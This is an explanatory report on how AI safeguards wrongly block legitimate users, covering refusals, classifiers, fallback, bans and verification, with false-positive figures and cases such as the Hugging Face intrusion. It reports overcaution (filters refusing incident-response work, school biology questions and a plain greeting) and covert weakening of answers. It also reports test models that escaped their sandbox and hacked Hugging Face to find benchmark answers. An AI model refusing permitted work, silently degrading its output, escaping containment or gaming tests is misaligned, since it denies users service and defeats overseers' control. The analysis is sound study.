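# Wrongful unavailability: how AI regulation, incident reporting and liability treat safeguards that block legitimate users

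## What availability means, and how a safeguard can take an AI service away

Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sell access to AI over the internet and try to stop customers from using it to write malware or develop biological weapons. Their safeguards include training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests, checking identities and banning accounts. These safeguards sometimes block legitimate users, such as a pharmacist who asks about a toxic dose or a security engineer who pastes in an attacker's code. Wrongful unavailability is the loss of service that results when a safeguard treats a legitimate user or request as a threat.

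AI laws increasingly require developers to report serious incidents, and telephone and electricity companies have long had to account for interruptions. Whether any duty of this kind applies when a safeguard wrongly blocks an AI user, and whether that user can claim compensation, depends first on what counts as losing a service.

### Availability and uptime

Information security has three classic aims. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data, and integrity means nobody can alter it without authority. Availability means the data or service is there when an authorised person needs it. The US standards agency NIST collects official definitions of the term in its glossary entry *availability*. US federal information-security law defines it as "timely and reliable access to and use of information", and an international standard from 1989 defines it as being "accessible and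 usable on demand by an authorized entity".

The 1989 wording covers only access by authorised users, so locking out a thief does not reduce availability. Neither wording mentions the cause of the loss, so a filter that blocks an authorised user reduces availability for that user just as a cut cable would.

Engineers put a number on this. AWS's *Availability*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, gives the usual formula:

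Availability = time available for use ÷ total time

A service promised to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for 0.1% of the year, or 8.76 hours. Google's *Availability Table* gives the same figure, and about 53 minutes a year for 99.99%. AWS defines "available for use" as performing the agreed function successfully when required, which is a stricter test than whether the servers respond.

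Measuring availability by time works poorly when a service fails for some people and works for others. Google recommends measuring the share of failed operations in such cases, and AWS offers a second formula that divides successful responses by valid requests. For AI services, the result of the AWS formula depends heavily on whether a benign question that a filter rejected counts as a valid request, and whether the rejection counts as a successful response.

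### How a safeguard removes service

The mildest loss of availability is a refusal by the model itself. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials, and warned that its safeguards might affect security professionals while it calibrated them. The model refuses by writing a reply that says so, and the customer's software receives it like any other answer.

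Providers also filter the main model's inputs and outputs with separate, smaller AI systems called classifiers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so content that the user never typed can trigger a block. The block can come before the answer starts or partway through it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company bills for blocks in biology and two other categories even when the customer receives no output, so a biologist whose legitimate request is blocked still pays. Anthropic does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and it chose categories where it measures few false positives, meaning legitimate requests that a safeguard treats as harmful.

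OpenAI sometimes holds a response back while it runs an extra check, then either releases it or displays "This content can't be shown". After a burst of cybersecurity or biology requests that its systems flag as risky, it may check every request from that account for a while, on any subject. OpenAI says a notice does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. The delay is a small loss for most people, but it could still count as a loss of availability because the federal definition includes the word "timely".

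With fallback, the provider passes a flagged request to a less capable model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 as its most capable model for general use, uses fallback for most blocked requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a visible notice, a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it, and a model menu that stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Anthropic expects the weaker model to answer most legitimate requests well, and it probably does for everyday questions. Businesses that build on Claude through its programming interface (the API) have to turn on fallback themselves. Until they do, their users get no answer to a blocked request.

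Fallback can also happen without notice. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quotes the company's plan to add notices telling people "that they are being rerouted", which implies that rerouting began before the notices did. Anthropic went further with Fable 5, which gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about building frontier AI systems without telling the user, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, and the company apologised and made the restriction visible. Silent weakening is the hardest loss for users to complain about, because they get a plausible answer and have no reason to suspect a better one exists.

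Suspending an account cuts the user off from the whole service at once. Anthropic's grounds for suspension include repeated policy violations, sign-up from an unsupported location and breaches of its terms, and suspended users can appeal through a form. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, so slightly more than one appeal in ten succeeded. The number of mistaken bans could be much higher or lower than 42,000, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and the company may readmit some users it had banned correctly.

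Users must apply for access to some capabilities. OpenAI's programme for security work, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue reduces refusals on some models for verified defensive work, while Red adds specialised hacking models and covers more of the general ones. Individuals must have a paid plan, register a physical security key and prove their identity, and with rare exceptions they can get only Blue. Blue has no effect on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. A self-employed penetration tester, whom clients pay to attack their systems, may therefore pass every check and still be subject to the standard filters on those models.

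Finally, a provider can withdraw a whole model. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, because of a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for all customers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that it could not check nationality in real time. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

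### Outages, and what makes a loss wrongful

An outage is a loss of service caused by a technical fault or overload, and it usually affects many users at once. OpenAI has described a typical case in which logins failed across ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex. The cause was a configuration change that was incompatible with a service already running, not a judgment that any user was dangerous. After engineers rolled the change back, a bug in the deployment system reapplied it and caused a second disruption.

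Wrongful unavailability requires three conditions. The user must be legitimate, which rules out a thief with a stolen password. The law and the provider's terms must both permit the user's purpose. And the safeguard must have blocked access because it mistakenly classified the user or the request as harmful.

Providers make some of these mistakes knowingly, which complicates the last condition. Anthropic sets its classifiers with what it calls a safety margin, so that they also catch requests that are probably benign, and it made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier launch. Each harmless request they catch is still a false positive, a term Anthropic itself uses. "Wrongful" here describes what happened to the user, whether or not the provider was at fault, since a company might reasonably accept many such errors to prevent one catastrophe.

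In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed its biology filter but kept diverting requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design away from Fable 5, even when they came from real researchers. Those blocks are correct under Anthropic's own rule. A company can therefore reduce its count of wrongful blocks either by improving its filter or by forbidding more. Anyone comparing such counts needs to see the rule as well as the errors.

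The June withdrawal also falls outside the definition, because every customer lost the model even though no safeguard had misclassified any of them. It was a protective cut-off, a deliberate interruption meant to prevent a greater harm, so the question is whether the danger justified it. Anthropic's own tests suggested that the danger was slight, since weaker models could find the same software flaws.

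### Why the status page can stay green

Most online services publish a status page. On 10 June 2026, Anthropic's page displayed "All Systems Operational" and listed no incidents for that day (Anthropic, 2026). The company had launched Fable 5 the day before and had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries on it, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The status page was accurate about what it measured, including 98.82% uptime for the claude.ai website over 90 days, or about 25 hours of downtime. But it had no category for a working service that refused almost all queries on a subject.

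Web software marks the outcome of each request with a code, such as 200 for success, 404 for something not found, or a number in the 500s for a server failure. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns developers that a classifier's refusal arrives with code 200, so monitoring that looks only at error rates will miss it. A request to a withdrawn model, by contrast, returns an error. Willison (2026) was sending Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute on 12 June when it was withdrawn, and logged a reply to attempt 36 followed by a 404 error on attempt 37.

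An average availability figure can hide a complete loss of service for one group of users. Suppose a service receives a million valid requests in a month and 1,000 fail through technical faults. Its availability is 99.9%. Now suppose its filter also wrongly rejects all 1,000 requests from one security team, returning code 200 each time. The published figure is still 99.9%. Counting the rejections as failures would lower it only to 99.8%, although the team had no service at all. OpenAI's *System status* says that its figures are aggregates across all tiers, models and error types, and that an individual customer's availability may vary.

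Providers sometimes report large safeguard errors on their status pages. IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's log for 5 June 2026, records that a fault had "incorrectly suspended" some accounts. OpenAI declared a full recovery at 4:09 p.m. but was still finding affected users five hours later. IsDown's *Codex Usage Limits Depleting Faster Than Expected* (2026), another entry from that month, records that systems meant to catch fraud wrongly limited certain accounts for about three days. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the withdrawal of those two models as "minor".

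In each of these cases, the provider knew that something unusual had happened to a group of customers. But a filter that misclassifies one hospital's question appears to the provider to be working correctly. Technical trouble, by contrast, can be logged even when it is brief. On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) logged four minutes of overload errors on two models.

### Four test events

This report uses four invented events to ask the same questions about each law, database and liability rule. In the fourth, one company, the provider, develops and supplies the AI model, and another, the deployer, uses the system in its own work.

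1. A configuration fault takes a general-purpose chatbot offline for six hours. All its users lose it, and nobody is hurt.
2. Attackers are inside a company's network. Its security team sends the attack logs to an AI model for analysis, and the provider's filter takes the team for hackers and blocks the requests while the attack goes on. Something close to this happened to the AI platform Hugging Face, by the account in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).
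3. A provider's automated checks wrongly suspend the account of a small firm that relies on the service for its daily work. The firm gets it back after five days. In a post titled *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, one business gives its own, unconfirmed account of a similar ban, and complains that its administrators could not even open the billing page.
4. A hospital, the deployer, uses a medical system that runs on a provider's model. The system should warn a doctor about a dangerous combination of drugs. The filter mistakes the warning for advice on poisoning and withholds it, the doctor prescribes the drugs, and the patient is harmed.

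Event 4 is the least similar to the cases above, though it involves an ordinary error. Until August 2026, Fable 5's filter diverted everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, along with clinical tasks from healthcare professionals.

A status page would certainly show the first event, but probably none of the others, including the one that injures somebody. Some legal definitions of an incident depend instead on the kind of harm, and others on its cause. Which of these four events must anyone report, and to whom?

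## Why safeguards block legitimate users, and how often

In three of the four test events, a safeguard treats a legitimate user as a threat. How often this happens matters for any reporting duty, because a rule that works for a few dozen mistakes a year would be unworkable at 10,000 a day. A large service could easily reach that number even if its filter passes 99.9% of legitimate requests.

### How a filter decides

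A typical filter starts with a classifier, which scores how likely a request is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold that the provider chose in advance, the system blocks the request or sends it to a fallback. Otherwise, the request goes to the main model.

For biology, Anthropic writes rules about what to allow and what to block, prepares training examples based on those rules, and trains the classifier on them. When it narrowed the filter in August 2026, it rewrote the rules with more detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier.

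For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the filter should always block.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing. Security professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic allows many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as its safety margin.
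- Benign use, which includes log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works. Anthropic regards blocks here as probable false positives.

The security team in event 2 wants its attack logs analysed, so by Anthropic's own list its request is benign.

A filter can misclassify a request, for example by treating biology homework as weapons research, and better training can reduce such errors. But a request to break into a company's payroll system may read the same whether it comes from a hired tester or a thief. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A classifier often cannot determine either from the text alone, so more training would not help much.

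### Why most flags are false

Lowering the threshold catches more misuse and also blocks more legitimate requests. The invented figures below show the trade-off for a service that receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked | False share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 (80%) | about 1,000 (0.01%) | 92.6% |
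| Medium | 95 (95%) | about 10,000 (0.1%) | 99.1% |
| Low | 99 (99%) | about 100,000 (1%) | 99.9% |

At the medium setting, the filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 10,000, so over 99% of its roughly 10,095 flags are false. This happens because the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is so low. Legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a 0.1% error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in 100,000.

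As the threshold falls, the safeguard also blocks more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 9,000 more legitimate ones, or 600 for each harmful request stopped. Moving from medium to low stops four more harmful requests and blocks another 90,000 legitimate ones, or 22,500 for each harmful request stopped.

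A filter whose flags are 99% false may still be worth having. The medium setting blocks about 105 legitimate requests for every harmful one it stops. That is worthwhile if the harmful request would have helped someone build a biological weapon, but not if it would have produced spam. Anthropic defended its broad biology filter by arguing that misuse in that field could be catastrophic.

The harm from a wrongful block also varies. A student who is refused an answer about cell division can look it up elsewhere. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, that each refusal during a live attack forces the analyst to do the work by hand, so caution often helps the attacker. This is a strong objection to using one threshold for everybody, but a weaker objection to using a strict threshold for unknown users.

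### What an average hides

The medium filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests. If those blocks fell evenly on all users, a user whose job took 30 requests would have a 97% chance of finishing it without being blocked.

But suppose that security analysts send 50,000 of the 10 million requests and suffer all 10,000 wrongful blocks. Each of their requests then has a 20% chance of being blocked. A 30-request job would be blocked six times on average, and if the blocks are independent, its chance of finishing uninterrupted would be 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. The provider could still truthfully report an overall false-positive rate of 0.1%.

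In practice, one block probably makes another more likely. Anthropic warns that a user who switches back to Fable 5 after a fallback may trigger another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation. At the same average rate, clustered blocks affect fewer jobs than independent blocks would, but they interrupt each affected job more often.

Even a low rate of wrongful blocks can interrupt long automated jobs. An AI agent working through a large body of code may send a thousand requests without human input. If each request independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, the agent would finish without interruption only 37% of the time.

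### Measured rates for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic reported when it launched Fable 5 that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is also a share of sessions, which can each contain one request or hundreds. If every session had ten requests and the blocks were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of requests.

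The average also covers people with very different experiences. Most programmers probably never saw a block, while biologists had almost all requests in their own field blocked. Those who stopped using Fable 5 for biology would have lowered the average further, because requests they no longer sent could not trigger a block.

One way to isolate false positives is an over-refusal benchmark, a fixed set of harmless requests on which every refusal is a mistake. A small independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, did much the same with ordinary exam questions, before Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It put 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects, and repeated them with the older Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison. Opus answered all 120, while Fable 5's filter blocked 43, or 36%:

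| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The filter blocked questions about school biology more often than questions about virology, which suggests it was responding to the subject rather than the danger. Anthropic had chosen to block nearly all biology, but it acknowledged that this would produce many false positives, so it is fair to count these blocks as errors.

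The overall figure of 36% depends on the mix of subjects and would be lower if more of the questions were about philosophy. Fifteen computer-security questions are too few to show that the filter rarely blocks such questions, because a filter that blocked 18% of them would still pass all 15 about one time in twenty. Exam questions also differ from the work of security analysts, who paste in real code and logs. Anthropic tells users to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity.

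Capability tests show the effect indirectly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in testing affected by the safeguards. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, for a combined 22.0%. If the combined rate is a weighted average of the two, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. That is well above 5%, though a task in such a test may be much longer than an ordinary session.

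### Later adjustments

The filter has changed several times since launch. At the end of June, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked a reported method of bypassing the safeguards in over 99% of cases. The company warned that the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much.

In August, Anthropic announced that its narrower biology filter had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch post for the next version, applies the 85% only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on "medical or biology questions". Only the broadest of these three claims implies that professional biologists benefit from the change.

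A relative reduction also leaves the actual rate unknown. Falls from 100% to 15% and from 1% to 0.15% are both 85% reductions. If the improvement applied evenly to the school biology questions in the independent test, the filter would still block about one in seven of them.

The figure for cybersecurity has a similar problem. Anthropic announced that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, but elsewhere in the same post it described the change as about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool, Claude Code, and interventions include correct blocks. Part of the drop came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier filter often blocked. Users benefit either way, but the 60% figure does not measure how much better the filter has become at telling attackers from defenders.

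Anthropic's own test results give a rough idea of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. Fable's stricter safeguards probably account for most of the gap, although some of it could be chance.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's published numbers mostly measure how much its models refuse, without separating mistaken refusals from correct ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, OpenAI reported that its cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It acknowledged that the safeguards can cause friction for harmless users and offered an easy way to retry a request on a weaker model. The increase could mean that the safeguards stop far more attackers, far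 more defenders, or both.

OpenAI also measures how often its models complete high-risk security requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several software flaws into one attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* gives the results:

| Model and access | High-risk requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
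| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

The test consists of dangerous requests, most of which OpenAI means to refuse when they come from strangers, so the first row does not show a false-positive rate of 98.5%. OpenAI says that Daybreak Blue, its programme for verified defenders, removes the filters around the model, which "can also block legitimate defensive work". The second row is more surprising, because removing these filters raised completions by only half a percentage point. Sol's training makes it refuse most of these requests anyway. Defenders with more routine requests may gain much more from Blue, but this test does not measure that.

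OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes fewer unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol while also handling harmful requests more safely. A better classifier or better training can reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other. Complaints were still common in August, when Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates for security professionals across the leading models.

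### Verification as a remedy

In trusted-access programmes, users prove who they are and what work they do, and the provider relaxes some safeguards for them. This information, which a classifier lacks, could in principle let the provider tell a tester from a thief when both would send identical requests.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three tiers. Each gives access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions.

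| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and writing attack tools | Organisations only | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, reviewed with the US government | None |

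An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, from October 2026, gave a single target of seven business days. It also listed reasons for turning an organisation down, including the organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

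The entry requirements favour established firms. A testing company can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Without either, a small firm needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. Firms that work on customers' systems also need separate approval for each service they offer, which takes about a week.

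Users also have to give up some privacy. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example during an appeal, but says it does not use them to train its models. The programme also requires members to let Anthropic retain their data to watch for misuse, unless their organisation already has an exemption. For a security team, that data may include a client's logs or unpublished flaws in its own product, so the team gives up some confidentiality in return for availability.

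Some users will decide that the verification process is too much trouble. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an engineer's account of being blocked by Claude while fixing his own product. He objected to the wait, the identity check and the data retention, and used a different model instead. Two days and a passport scan seem reasonable for a professional who does security work every week, but much less so for a developer who needs to fix one bug.

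Users also have to be verified before an emergency. The team in event 2 could probably qualify for Defense Access, but a decision in two days would be little help with attackers already inside the network. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be wrongly blocked. Approval also changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified analyst whose malware report mentions a virus laboratory could still trigger the biology filter.

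OpenAI's Daybreak has similar limits. OpenAI asks applicants about their organisation, security work and identity, but gives no target time for a decision. Approval does not include zero data retention by default, and members may not use Daybreak to serve customers. Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it and, in some tools, the user also turns it on, so an approved defender who misses a setting still gets the standard refusals. According to a reply to a rejected applicant in the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, about an OpenAI access programme for security work, verification did not allow retries or appeals. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days.

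Biologists have fewer options. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, the programme had enrolled only its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations.

### Figures that providers do not publish

No provider appears to publish the most useful number, the share of legitimate requests that its current filters block in live traffic. Anthropic's classifier figures from January 2025 are too old to show how Fable 5 or its successors perform. There also seem to be no public figures for how long wrongly blocked users wait to regain service, or for block rates by profession, which would show whether a group like the analysts above is blocked often despite a low average. Neither company appears to report how many people apply to its verification programme,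 how many it rejects, or how often its filters still block those it accepts.

Anthropic's help page lists biology, distillation (copying a model's abilities by training on its answers) and frontier AI development as the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest. The page gives no numbers, but Anthropic must have compared rates across subjects to make this claim. Cybersecurity is the only other area on its list of safeguards, which implies that mistakes are more common there.

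It is hard to measure exactly how often safeguards block legitimate users, because someone has to review a sample of blocked requests and judge which were legitimate. Reviewers may disagree about borderline cases, and they need access to what users wrote. Anthropic retains most traffic from its strongest models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives, but requests from customers with zero data retention are harder to include in a review. A provider could avoid the privacy problem by testing a filter on a fixed set of harmless questions after every change.

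Customers can also count refusals themselves. Bianco advises security teams to monitor how often models refuse their requests and to plan for the refusals. A team that does so learns its own refusal rate, but not whether other security teams, hospitals or laboratories have the same problem.

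## What blocked users have lost: the documented cases

Providers publish few figures on wrongful blocks, so most evidence of the harm comes from users who publicly described their own experiences. The fullest account comes from Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, leading commercial models refused to help it investigate a break-in. Other users had smaller losses, such as a worse answer, an interrupted coding session or a few days without access to an account.

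### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attackers were AI models that OpenAI was testing. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the test, ExploitGym, as a set of 898 problems in which a model must write working attack code for a known software flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that normally apply to customers. The models escaped from their isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a program that downloaded software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

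The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July and ended on the afternoon of 13 July, after the company's security team cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). A malicious dataset that Hugging Face was processing let the attacker run code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then collected passwords and keys and, over a weekend, moved into several internal systems.

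Hugging Face found the intrusion with the help of an AI system that sorts security alerts. The team then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the attacker had done, which credentials it had touched, and which of its actions were decoys. Reading the log by hand would have taken days, so the team planned to have AI agents do it.

The team first sent the log to frontier models through commercial APIs. The log contained real attack commands, code for exploiting software flaws and traces of the channel the attacker used to control its tools. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

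The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, developed by the Beijing company Z.ai. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but said this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, drew a broader conclusion. He argued that American companies should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission".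 His business depends on open models, but he is not the only source for the company's account of the refusals, since more than 130 people signed the later technical report.

### What the refusals cost

In its first statement, Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. In its technical report of 27 July, it identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face had first blamed "providers", in the plural, so the team may also have tried another company's models.

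These blocks were errors by Anthropic's own standard, since it lists log analysis and incident response as benign uses. Fable 5 passes flagged cybersecurity requests to an older Opus model, but Opus was also refusing, so this fallback would probably not have solved the problem.

Bianco, writing for Cisco Talos in August, stated that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face had not said so itself, and its disclosure included no figure for lost time. Some delay seems almost certain, because the team had to set up a different model during an emergency, but it could have been an hour or a day.

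It is also unknown whether the delay made the damage worse, though the dates suggest that it did not add much. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and the attacker's last action came on the Monday. The attacker therefore had perhaps a day in the network after detection, possibly only a few hours, and some or all of the refusals may have come after it had gone. A larger delay came earlier, when, by noze's summary, several of the company's security tools picked up signs of the attack but the alerts did not get the priority they needed.

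During the intrusion, the attacker read five datasets containing answers to security tests. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because leftover test code looked just like hidden malware. The company found no changes to its public models or datasets and reported that no user data was taken. It has not attributed any of the damage to the refusals.

The same refusals could have done much more harm to a company with no substitute model. The attacker had encoded its traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed passwords and keys. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to work out the encoding, then decoded the traffic and found the rest. A company that missed the other three-quarters might leave many of them working. It could protect itself by replacing every credential, which Hugging Face began to do as a precaution, but that is slow and disruptive for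 a large organisation.

### Advice after the attack

Bianco thinks Hugging Face avoided worse harm because hosting open-weight models is its business. He argues that most security teams have neither the computing power nor the staff to run a leading model themselves. In a follow-up, *Sorry, I can’t help with that* (2026), he warned that a refusal can slow or even halt an automated investigation. A person then has to step in, and the attacker can use that time to finish the attack.

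He accepts safeguards but wants security teams to set their own and be able to lift them temporarily. Cisco sells incident response and other security services, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they are at risk. His main example is also the Hugging Face case, so his articles are better read as an expert's interpretation of that case than as evidence that such lockouts are common.

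The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, published its review of the attack, *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), on 27 July. Hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed the document. Rob T. Lee, a co-author, summarised its advice for SANS, a security training organisation. He recommends testing an open-weight model on security work before an attack so that it can serve as a fallback, and writes that an exception process is not a fallback.

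The timing at Hugging Face supports Lee. Anthropic now aims to decide within two days whether to give a defender looser safeguards, and Hugging Face shut its attacker out faster than that. Lee also recommends rebuilding systems from clean copies instead of reconstructing everything the attacker did. This would make a company less dependent on AI analysis of its logs, although the company would still need to know which credentials to replace.

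However, a small firm that follows the advice to keep a spare model has to pay for hardware and expertise it may never need, even though the error was in its provider's filter. A count of blocked requests would not include that cost.

OpenAI responded on 21 July by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme and promising to help its teams use OpenAI's models for defence. The offer may help in the next attack, but it did not address the refusals that Hugging Face had reported from Anthropic's models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

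### Developers who lost a model mid-task

A refusal can also stop ordinary software work. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the AI educator Andrew Ng (2026) describes trying to use two leading coding tools to find security flaws in OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent he had released with a colleague. He reports that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped out possible attacks on the program and then refused to continue. Claude Code, running Fable 5, tried to switch to a weaker model. His team completed the review with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

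Ng could see no security benefit in refusing to help developers find flaws in their own code. But OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could submit the same files with the same request, and the provider would have to know who was asking to tell them apart. At that time, Fable 5's filter often blocked searches for vulnerabilities under a rule that Anthropic relaxed in its next version. The Claude block may therefore have followed the rule correctly, even though the user was legitimate.

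Ng's account is first-hand, but he promotes both open models and the tool he used as a replacement. He does not report how much time his team lost or any resulting harm. An engineer wrote about Claude blocking him while he was fixing his own product, and he too moved to another model.

Mike Famulare's case is harder to explain as the result of a cautious rule. He is a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. After Fable 5's launch in June 2026, he filed a public bug report saying that Claude Code was switching him to Opus 4.8 at the start of "essentially every session". In one of these sessions he had typed only "hello!". *It blocked us at 'hello'*, a news article about launch complaints, quotes his report and lists several other reports about harmless messages.

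Famulare wrote that the tool had not read any files or called any other tools before the switch. That seems to rule out a dangerous document in his project as the cause. Something attached to his account or the tool's standing instructions might have triggered the filter, but his report does not show which.

He still had Opus 4.8, so he lost quality but not access. He called the switch "silent". Anthropic says its chat app shows a notice when fallback happens, but a programmer using a different tool can evidently miss the change. Someone who misses it may blame the weaker results on the model or on their own instructions.

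### Biology and health questions

The largest group of users affected at the launch of Fable 5 was people with questions about biology. Anthropic knew that its broad filter would frustrate them, but argued that blocking the subject allowed it to release the model to everybody else without waiting for a more precise filter. The earlier release benefited users such as programmers, but the harm fell on biologists, whose questions were blocked.

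The broad biology filter was active for about 40 days. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and Anthropic had narrowed the filter by 7 August, when Constantin (2026) reported the change in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Nobody could use the model for 19 of those 59 days because of the June withdrawal, which Newsday traces to a report by researchers at Amazon. Virologists and toxicologists were blocked for longer because Anthropic deliberately kept the filter on their subjects.

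Most of these users could fall back on Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best widely available model weeks before. The difference was probably trivial for a student. A researcher who needed Fable 5's extra ability may have lost more, but nobody appears to have measured how much.

Health questions are a more worrying case, because the person asking may be unable to tell a good answer from a poor one. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) studied how Fable 5 handled such questions when it was first deployed. They point out that audits of medical AI check for unsafe answers but not for harmless questions left unanswered. A system that refused to discuss chest pain could therefore get a perfect safety score.

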